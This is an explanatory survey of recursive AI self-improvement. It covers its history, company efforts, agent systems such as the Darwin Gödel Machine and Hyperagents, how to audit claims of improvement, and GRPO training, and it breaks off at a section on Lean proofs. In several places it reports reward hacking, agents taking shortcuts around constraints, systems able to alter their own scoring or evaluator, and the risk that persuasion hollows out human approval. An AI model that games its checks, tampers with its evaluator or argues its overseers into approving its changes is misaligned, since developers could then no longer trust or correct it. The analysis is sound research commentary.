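# Deliberately designing AI self-improvement, and whether developers can control it

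## What it means to design self-improvement into an AI system

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system changes itself or builds its successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1950s, but it remained a thought experiment for decades because no program could do useful work on its own design. Today's AI models write much of the code at the companies that make them, and several companies have made RSI an explicit aim. As of December 2026, however, no laboratory reports a system that designs and trains its own successor without people.

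### How a model becomes an agent

These systems are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, though nobody programmed these into it.

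Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people, another model, or a mechanical check such as a proof checker or a unit test (a short program that tests whether other code gives the right output). Researchers call a mechanically computed reward a verifiable reward. Because training acts on the score alone, it will also reinforce reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. The standard example is a coding model that edits a test so that its broken program passes.

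A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the code, instructions, memory and tools around it. The harness gives the model a task, runs any command the model writes in reply, returns the result, and repeats this until a stopping rule applies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

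A harness consists of readable files, which an agent with access to them can edit in minutes. Changing the model's weights takes further training, and nobody can tell from the new numbers how the model has changed.

### Four things that go by one name

Suppose a company owns an agent that repairs faulty software. Its engineers may use the agent to write code for training their next model. This use of AI speeds up human researchers, but the agent itself doesn't change, and people decide what to train.

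The company may instead set the agent to work on a data-compression program until the program runs twice as fast. This improves the program but, again, not the agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that revises its own answers: saving a better answer does not count as improving the agent unless the revision also changes something the agent will reuse, such as its weights or harness.

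Next, the agent might rewrite its own instructions and tools. An evaluator, meaning the test, checker or judge that decides which changes stay, scores the new version, and the company keeps it if it repairs more bugs. This system retains changes to itself, but a version that is better at repairing bugs may be no better at rewriting agents. The process is recursive in the full sense only if the new version also finds better changes than the old version would have found, because the system has then become better at improving itself.

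Liu and colleagues give the process a compact form:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

*X* is what is being modified at round *k*, *Φ* is the feedback, and *I* is the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes. Liu and colleagues also count judging and selecting changes among the improver's jobs, but keeping the evaluator separate makes it easier to see who can accept a change. The small *k* on the *I* indicates that the improver itself can change between rounds. If it is the same in round fifty as in round one, the system has been improved fifty times but not recursively, however good *X* has become.

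A rising score therefore does not show that a system has become better at making improvements. To test that, researchers need to swap improvers, giving an earlier and a later one the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. They should also compare the results on a held-out test that nobody used to choose among changes, since repeated selection on a single test can raise the score on that test and little else. Liu and colleagues describe one such swap for a system called AIDE², which had made a series of accepted rewrites to a research agent while the outer program proposing them stayed fixed. When its developers used one of the resulting agents as the improver, it did about as well as the original improver. The rewrites had produced real gains, but the comparison left open whether the system had become any better at producing them.

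Self-improving systems also differ in how much of the work people still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, and need not be one program rewriting itself. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group whose members soon found that they meant different things by recursive self-improvement (RSI). One question is whether it counts as RSI if people are still necessary for some steps but the whole process goes much faster, which Conitzer says already seems to be the case. Another is whether it counts if the AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve its own proposals. The term "full RSI" is best kept for the demanding case, in which improvements lead to further improvements and the system does the designing and training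 without people.

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good described the self-improvement mechanism as early as 1959, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good (1962) suggested that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, we could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. We could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

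Three years later, Good (1965) made the famous statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The full sentence, which the essay *Technological Singularity* quotes, adds a condition that is often left out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century, which was wrong. The prediction that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better now.

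The four-way distinction shows a gap in the argument. If a machine can design a better one, we still don't know how much better it will be, or whether each step gets easier or harder than the one before.

Good's machine acquires its skill at design along with all its other skills, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed making self-modification the plan from the start. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) says he invented the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to do so again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to build new technology of its own.

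Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, distinguished weak from strong self-improvement, and later surveys still rely on this distinction. In a weakly self-improving process, a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, while the brain stays much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver better. Yudkowsky expected programmers to do nearly all the work at first, because an early seed AI would be poor at making improvements. He also cautioned that the exponential growth of human culture is little evidence of how fast a process with a different structure would run.

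### Self-improvement nobody asked for, and self-improvement by design

Much of the older worry concerned systems whose makers never intended them to improve themselves. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. He reasoned that almost any goal, even a harmless one, is easier to reach with better abilities. This claim is disputed, since a system might equally have reason not to build a successor whose goals differ from its own.

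Developers who design self-improvement into a system build the loop themselves, so they don't have to infer the system's inclinations. They make at least three choices. They decide what the system may change, such as its harness, weights, training data, or perhaps its improver. They also decide what signal selects among changes and who approves the result. Chen and colleagues describe three arrangements for approval: a person reviews every change, an automatic signal approves changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system generates, validates and applies its own changes in a closed loop. Almost all of the 1,250 papers in their survey use the second arrangement, with a fixed outside evaluator. They say the risk is concentrated in closed loops that can also rewrite the evaluator, because such a system can change what counts as better.

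Designing self-improvement into a system can also make it easier for the system to improve itself in ways nobody requested, because it already has the access, tools and computing budget it would otherwise have to obtain. A developer who doubts Omohundro's argument therefore still has reason to ask whether the system makes only the changes it has permission to make.

"Design" may be too strong a word for this. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI is "grown more than designed". He explains that it comes from repeating one simple optimization step many times with an immense amount of computing power, which produces a system whose overall action nobody can fully describe. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people running them. Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to read its own source code to see how its intelligence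 worked. A present-day model has no equivalent to read, because although its training program is legible, its abilities are stored in weights that are not.

Designers still decide a good deal, but nearly all of it lies outside the model itself. Developers pick the text, the tasks, the rewards, the harness, the tests, the size of the run and the version to build on next. They are in something like the position of a plant breeder, who chooses which seedlings to keep but could not design a leaf. A system that improves itself by these means is in the same position, because it can change the conditions of training but then has to test the result. This makes the choice of training signal more important than its place on the list suggests. Pachocki reports that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, so a self-improvement loop left to run will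 by default widen that gap.

### Who is trying

OpenAI has a team named for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The team's job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes systems meant to speed up the company's research and ultimately conduct it. New staff would write evaluations of research judgment, turn the models' failures into training data, and build harnesses and reinforcement-learning tasks to supply missing skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Pachocki is steering the research this way because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he adds that this does not make rapid acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole. OpenAI also concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. *A New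 Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic warn of self-improving AI while working to build it.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has founded an RSI Lab to redesign AI development with AI. It plans to start with models made for use as agents, move on to automated research, and then build agents that write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying models, all with far less computing power than the leading American and Chinese companies use. Sakana acknowledges in its announcement that, during two years of earlier work, some self-modifications passed benchmarks and then failed in deployment, and some agents found shortcuts around their constraints. Conitzer lists several start-ups as well. One, named Recursive, promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website; others are Ricursive Intelligence,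 Mirendil and Discovery Loop.

Targets and team names are evidence of what developers intend, but weak evidence of how close anyone is, and some readers suspect they are marketing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written in the week of Anthropic's stock-market listing, calls RSI a speculative concept and asks what the "self" in it is. Conitzer agrees that companies nearing a listing deserve scepticism, but wonders whether any firm would advertise how much damage its product could do.

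Current AI systems can do some of the work of improving AI, but they have not been shown to do all of it on their own. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked a commercial AI to train as large a language model as it could. It did so from a single prompt and tried out improvements when asked, but the resulting model was far less capable than the AI that trained it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that nobody has established reliably accelerating improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. Inside the laboratories, AI now carries out much of the research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as a system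 designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "We are not there yet". Anthropic's models still trail people in choosing which problems to pursue. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper describes a stage like this, in which the AI does a significant share of the work but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress.

### What there is to control

Control of a self-improving AI system is its developers' ability to set its goals, see what it does, and stop or reverse it. This differs from alignment, which is the degree to which the system pursues what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Developers may still control a badly aligned system if they notice the problem and can intervene. They might rarely need to intervene in a well-aligned system, but they couldn't confirm that it was well aligned without being able to see what it does.

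OpenAI's account of its own practice touches on all three abilities. It says that people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. But these decisions may become a formality as the AI does more of the work behind them. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. The judge has full authority to disagree but may never do so. Developers can also reverse a change by restoring an old harness or old weights, but this does not undo anything the newer version has already done outside the company.

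AI laboratories have trained systems that surpass people in parts of both mathematics and persuasion, but formal proofs are far easier to evaluate than persuasion. When a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can mechanically confirm that every step follows. The check takes little enough compute to run millions of times during training, and eloquence doesn't affect the result. However, it doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the intended question. Persuasion has no equivalent check. Researchers have to ask people what they think before and after, which is slow, and the answers don't show whether a sound argument or a trick changed someone's mind. Using a model in place of the human audience would be faster, but training might then teach the system to persuade that model rather than people.

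Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows the ranking. But weak evaluation evidently doesn't keep an ability from developing; it mostly makes it harder to know which ability developed. Persuasion is harder to evaluate than mathematics, yet Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's essay, drew attention in his newsletter to a study in which language models out-persuaded people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Unlike mathematics, persuasion also directly affects control, because the people who approve a system's changes can be persuaded. Conitzer's fear about human approval is that people will lose track of what is going on and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

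## Agents that rewrite their own code and tools

Most published self-improving agents leave the model alone and change the harness, because editing its files is so much quicker than training new weights.

A theoretical ancestor of this approach is the Gödel machine, a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in the 2000s. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such a proof for a practical agent. Even a tool for running tests, for instance, may help one model and confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof and describes a system that tries each change instead, running the new version on a benchmark and recording the score.

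### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The run begins with one simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has a tool for running shell commands and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. This agent is the first entry in an archive of every working version the run produces.

Each round starts by drawing a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for some agents than for others. An agent's weight in the draw is

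*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. Its chance of selection is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours agents that the search has neglected. An agent that solves half the tasks but has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is more than twice as likely to pick it. Even an agent stuck at 20% keeps a small chance (0.05 if childless).

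A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, and the benchmark's hidden tests for that task, and proposes one improvement. o1 is instructed not to propose fixes that would help only with that task. The parent receives the proposal as though it were an ordinary software request and implements it in its own code, producing the child. Because o1 diagnoses the problem and the agent writes the code, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes the method as a joint update by an agent and a teacher.

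Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the agents on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. A child first attempts ten tasks, which show whether it still functions. If it does, it attempts fifty more on SWE-bench, and the strongest children attempt two hundred in total.

A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent. About half the children in the SWE-bench run met this standard, and the rest were discarded. The lenient rule mattered because the best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents and would have been discarded under a rule that kept only improvements.

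After eighty rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of that benchmark's tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figures are more reliable because most of those tasks weren't used to choose among agents.

The changes were sensible engineering. The agent added options to its editor for showing selected lines and replacing a single string. It also began making several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and using another model call to choose the best one. With these changes, it did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

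Some of the improvement carried over to other models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, against 19.0% in the original harness. The harness evolved on Polyglot raised the model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count both results as signs of generality, but the second seems to be weak evidence for it.

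### What the controls show

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

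The third row is the control for self-modification. In that version the original agent did all the editing, so improving an agent could not make it better at editing agents. It still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, which means well over half of the headline result did not require recursion.

Without the archive, the method hardly worked, because a bad edit became the starting point for everything after it. Results from this version also make it harder to conclude that the evolved agents were more reliable at editing themselves. In the full method, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote every change. But the figure was also 32.5% without the archive, even though agents in that version modified themselves too.

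### What later systems opened to change

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents that score better on coding tasks will also be better at rewriting themselves. This is reasonable when both are programming tasks, but evolving an agent to write better poetry would not make it better at rewriting itself. Even in coding, people wrote the step that decided what to improve, and no agent could change it.

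Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Meta made that step editable in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify the whole program, including itself. The meta agent starts with little more than the locations of the code and past results and the number of rounds remaining. The archive and the random choice of parents come from the earlier system.

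On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. In one run outside coding, it had to predict which machine-learning papers a conference had accepted and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score on held-out tests rose from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. When the meta agent could not change, the scores were 0 for the papers and 0.21 for the robot.

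The first agent scored zero at reviewing because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. Fairer comparisons are an existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.63, and the older Darwin Gödel Machine after people had rewritten its diagnosis step for these two jobs. That version scored 0.59 and 0.35, and the difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant. The editable improver had roughly replaced the human customisation, which is useful, but less so than the jump from zero suggests.

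The meta agents also built tools for themselves, none of them specific to papers or robots. One agent wrote a performance tracker that stored each generation's scores and computed whether the recent average was higher than the one before. Another tool was a memory of what earlier changes had done. It includes a note that the latest version had over-corrected and now accepted 94% of papers, and a later entry describes a fix.

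AIDE² returns to a fixed improver but applies it to work closer to AI development. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI started with a research agent that improves machine-learning programs, algorithms for combinatorial puzzles, and the harnesses of other agents. An outer agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years, proposes a rewrite of this research agent. The rewritten agent works through a set of tasks with a fixed sum of money for each, and the system keeps the rewrite only if its average grade is the best so far.

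Two details of the grading are worth copying. The agent sees only a public score while it works, but its grade comes from private data, so overfitting to the public score doesn't improve its grade. Every version also has the same budget, so none can win by using more resources.

In a run of eight days without human intervention, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the company's own engineered agent. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it developed the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also stopped pasting its whole history into each prompt, which made prompts between seven and about fifty times shorter on the held-out benchmarks and left money for more attempts. The final agent matched or beat the engineered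 one on four benchmarks outside the search, including one on weather-forecasting code unlike anything in the search. On a separate set of tasks, it gamed its tests less often than the starting agent.

Not every retained change had an effect. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the held-out runs, it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. This helped, but it also means the agent's code could affect how its own work was scored.

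The fourth system, RRSI, is meant to keep repeated selection from merely fitting an agent to the tasks used to select it. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) let an improver edit any part of a harness around Claude Opus 4.8, using 120 legal tasks for practice and three other office-work benchmarks as the test. With no restraint on the search, the practice score rose from 89.4 to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks rose only from 39.7 to 40.3, and the agent used more than twice as much text per attempt.

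Their remedy borrows from statistics, where regularization means penalising complexity so that a model does not fit noise. RRSI limits how many separate edits a proposal may contain, and the limit tightens as the run goes on. A critic model rejects any proposal that mentions the practice tasks' names, values or answers, and it does so before scoring, so that a high score can't tempt the search. The developers also ran the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varied by chance, and a candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than that amount. Where a candidate's gain exceeds the noise, any extra running cost has to satisfy

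Δ*C* ≤ *β*₀ + *β*₁Δ*S*

where Δ*C* is the proportional increase in cost, Δ*S* is the gain in score, and the two constants set how much expense a gain can justify. Components that stop contributing go on a list for deletion.

With these rules, the practice score reached only 90.5, but the average on other tasks rose to 43.6. Four earlier methods, given the same starting harness and number of candidates, all scored higher than RRSI on the practice tasks and lower on the others, where two ended up below the starting harness. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports a larger gap of the same kind. Its agents improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the coding tasks used for evolution, but gained only 10 and 13 points on two held-out benchmarks.

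In RRSI's coding trial, a standard harness with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 82.0% of SWE-bench Verified before any evolution, and RRSI raised this to 83.8%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tasks came from the same benchmark. Sixteen months of new models had raised the score more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's two weeks of harness rewriting did in 2025, and had left much less room for rewriting to improve it.

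In all four systems people decided a great deal in advance.

| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code, which also does the editing | Model weights, diagnosis step, benchmarks, archive and parent rule, number of rounds, sandbox and time limits |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the improver | Model weights, tasks and scoring, number of rounds, parent rule in the main experiments, sandbox without general internet access |
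| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Both models, the outer agent, tasks, money per task, rule for keeping a rewrite |
| RRSI | Any part of the harness | Model weights, practice tasks and graders, number of candidates, rules for proposing and accepting changes |

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that stops a program from affecting anything outside it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried letting hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents, but not in their main experiments. In RRSI, earlier edits and their results shape what the improver proposes next, but the procedure stays the same. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) therefore describes RRSI as recursive only at the level of the harness.

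### Five claims that are easy to confuse

All four systems produced better agents. Whether any produced a better improver is harder to say, and papers in this field often slide from one to the other. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate five claims and set out what each would take to establish:

- Product: the final system is better than the first. This needs tasks that nobody used to choose among changes, equal budgets, and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one that guided the search.
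- Accumulation: gains build up over the rounds. This needs an independent test of each retained version, on the same tasks throughout.
- Repeatability: running the whole loop again from the same start would also produce gains. This needs at least two independent runs, with the outcome of each tested.
- Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one, given the same starting system and budget.
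- Compounding: the improver's advantage itself grows over time.

A loop with an improver that never changes can satisfy the first three.

AIDE² has good evidence for the first claim from four outside benchmarks. The evidence that improvements accumulate is mixed, because the version from step 47 beat the final version on two of them. To test repeatability, Srikanth and colleagues ran the procedure twice more. One run kept two rewrites and the other kept four.

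Such counts are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that none of 99 rewrites is any better than the original, and that scores differ only by independent chance errors. The second version scored has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on down to one in a hundred. The expected number of accepted rewrites is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

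Chen, Zhu and Zheng derive this number as a reference point rather than a model of any real system. Versions tested on the same tasks tend to share errors, which lowers the number expected from luck. Still, two or four accepted rewrites are about what luck alone would produce, and seven is not much more. The main evidence for AIDE² is therefore its results on the outside benchmarks.

### The swap test

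The fourth claim needs a swap test. Let *g*(*s*, *I*) stand for the average gain, measured on independent tasks, when improver *I* works on starting system *s* with a fixed budget. For an earlier improver *I*₀ and a later one *I*₁, the improver gain at *s* is

Δ(*s*) = *g*(*s*, *I*₁) − *g*(*s*, *I*₀)

and the claim is that this is greater than zero.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 held-out tasks. In the first round, the original improver raises the agent's score to 50, and the improver is also rewritten. In the second round, the new improver raises the score from 50 to 58. Given a copy of the 50-task agent and the same budget, the original improver reaches only 54. From the same starting point, the new improver gains 8 and the old one 4, so Δ = 4. The improver got better, and the gain fell from 10 in the first round to 8 in the second because the easy gains had already been made. If the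 old improver had also reached 58, Δ would be zero and rewriting the improver would have added nothing at that point, although the finished agent would be just as good.

We cannot distinguish these cases using an ordinary run, however long it lasts, because each improver is paired only with the starting system from its own round. The swap test pairs an improver with a starting system from a different round.

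In the Darwin Gödel Machine's control run, the original agent wrote every change. The 11-point difference on SWE-bench between this run and the one with a changing improver is evidence that letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. It doesn't show that a late improver would beat an early one from the same start, because after the first few rounds the improvers in the two runs were working on different agents.

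Starting from equal scores is not enough to compare improvers fairly, because some systems are easier to improve than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagine two systems that both score zero, where any improver can add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. A later improver that worked on the second system would look far better than an earlier one that worked on the first, but the whole difference would come from the systems.

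### How often anyone checks

Chen, Zhu and Zheng then counted how often studies supply the evidence. They searched one large preprint archive for every paper up to 17 October 2026 with the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in its title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 reported building and testing a self-improving loop, and 90 of these called their own system RSI.

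Sixty percent of the 90 tested the result on tasks they had not used for any selection. Only 22% ran the full loop at least twice and audited the outcomes, while 73% either ran it once or did not report how many times they ran it. This is partly because a single run can take days or weeks.

Of the 26 papers that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a comparison involving the improver, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the new method. But only 4 papers compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting points and with equal budgets. Another 7 compared a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

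The real figures may be lower. An AI assistant did the first reading of the papers, and when a person independently coded a random sample, a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. In that sample, 45% of the RSI studies used fresh tasks and 14% audited repeated runs. The census also records what studies report, so where a test is missing, the improver may have got better without anyone having shown it.

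### The few direct tests

Three of the four matched comparisons favoured the later improver. In the clearest one, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) took a system that had already been through a round of improvement and improved it again in two ways, with the original improver and with a rewritten one, using the same budget and test data. The original added 4.9 points on average and the rewritten one added 7.2, a difference (Δ) of 2.3 points. A better improver should produce this kind of difference, but the result covers only one system under one budget.

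The other comparisons need more careful interpretation. In a system called MASS, a single model served as agent, evaluator and improver. Model judges reported gains, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat. In the fourth comparison, from an early program called STOP, the self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not when it ran on two weaker models. Rewriting an improver may help only if the model it runs on is capable enough.

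The AIDE² swap mentioned earlier, which Srikanth and colleagues call an ignition test, compared the agent discovered at step 47 with the engineered agent. Each had three runs of fifty steps from the same start. The discovered agent's final grade averaged 0.780, and the engineered agent's averaged 0.782. The discovered agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps rather than 40. This speedup would be valuable if it held up, but three runs are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues do not claim that it would.

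Hyperagents has the most striking result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improver and measured how far it could raise the score in fifty rounds. The median gain across five runs was 0 with the original improver and 0.63 with the evolved ones. The census does not count this as a swap test, because the researchers transferred the evolved task agents along with the improvers. Both kinds of task agent scored zero at the start, but agents with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve.

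A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November, after the census had closed, answers the objection. The gain was 0.62 when only the evolved improver was moved and it started from the original task agent, compared with 0.10 when only the evolved task agent was moved, so nearly all the benefit came from the improver. However, the original task agent scored zero on mathematics, as it had on papers, because it didn't produce answers in the required format. An improver that had already learned to fix this problem would have a large advantage in fixing it again, and the experiment doesn't separate that lesson from a broader skill at improving agents.

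Showing that improvement compounds would take a series of swap tests in which the later improver's lead kept growing, and none of these systems has been through one. *MetaRSI / RSI2* comes closest. Over five rounds, its system gained 26.2 points when the improver could change and 20.7 when it could not, and the gap widened every round. But after the first round the two versions were no longer improving the same system, so differences between the systems being improved, as well as between the improvers, might explain the widening gap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for compounding by letting the evolved hyperagents go on modifying themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Those hyperagents finished at 0.64, against 0.61 for hyperagents that had started from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

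## Training models past human mathematicians

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors left the model's weights unchanged, whereas training changes them. Mathematics is a good example of training a model on its own attempts, because a program can grade them.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer has a pretrained model and a collection of problems with known answers. A training program picks a problem and runs the model on it several times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token, a short piece of text, at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and moves to another problem.

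A widely used rule for sizing these shifts is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it with a model called DeepSeekMath and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later used the approach at larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same problem and gives it an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

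Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

Say the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two correct attempts add up to +3.46 and the six wrong ones to −3.46, so the group as a whole balances. (Some programs use a slightly different convention for the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

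Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes two limits GRPO places on these changes. Once an update has changed a token's probability by a set proportion, changing it further does not improve the training objective, and a penalty discourages drifting far from a reference copy of the model. Without these limits, one unrepresentative group of attempts could change the model a great deal.

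When a share *q* of the attempts is correct, the formula reduces to √((1 − *q*)/*q*) for a correct attempt and −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)) for a wrong one. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) works with this right-or-wrong case. For groups of eight it gives these values:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total size of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
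| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, which is sensible because it may contain a method the model seldom tries. But when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

This happens often with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups, because 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92. If it solves the problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups are uninformative. A variant called DAPO discards the uninformative groups and draws more problems in their place.

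The useful problems are therefore the ones a model sometimes solves, and these change as the model improves. If the collection of problems is fixed, the model will eventually solve some every time and the rest never, and more computing power then doesn't help much. This is why so much of the work on mathematical training concerns how to get new problems.

Checking only the final answer also gives the same reward to a sound attempt and to one with two errors that cancel out, so training reinforces both errors. The method fails altogether for proofs, because they have no final number to compare with an answer key.

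### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics as code. They write a statement and then a proof, and Lean's proof checker, a small program called the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. A shared library called Mathlib supplies the standard definitions and many known theorems.

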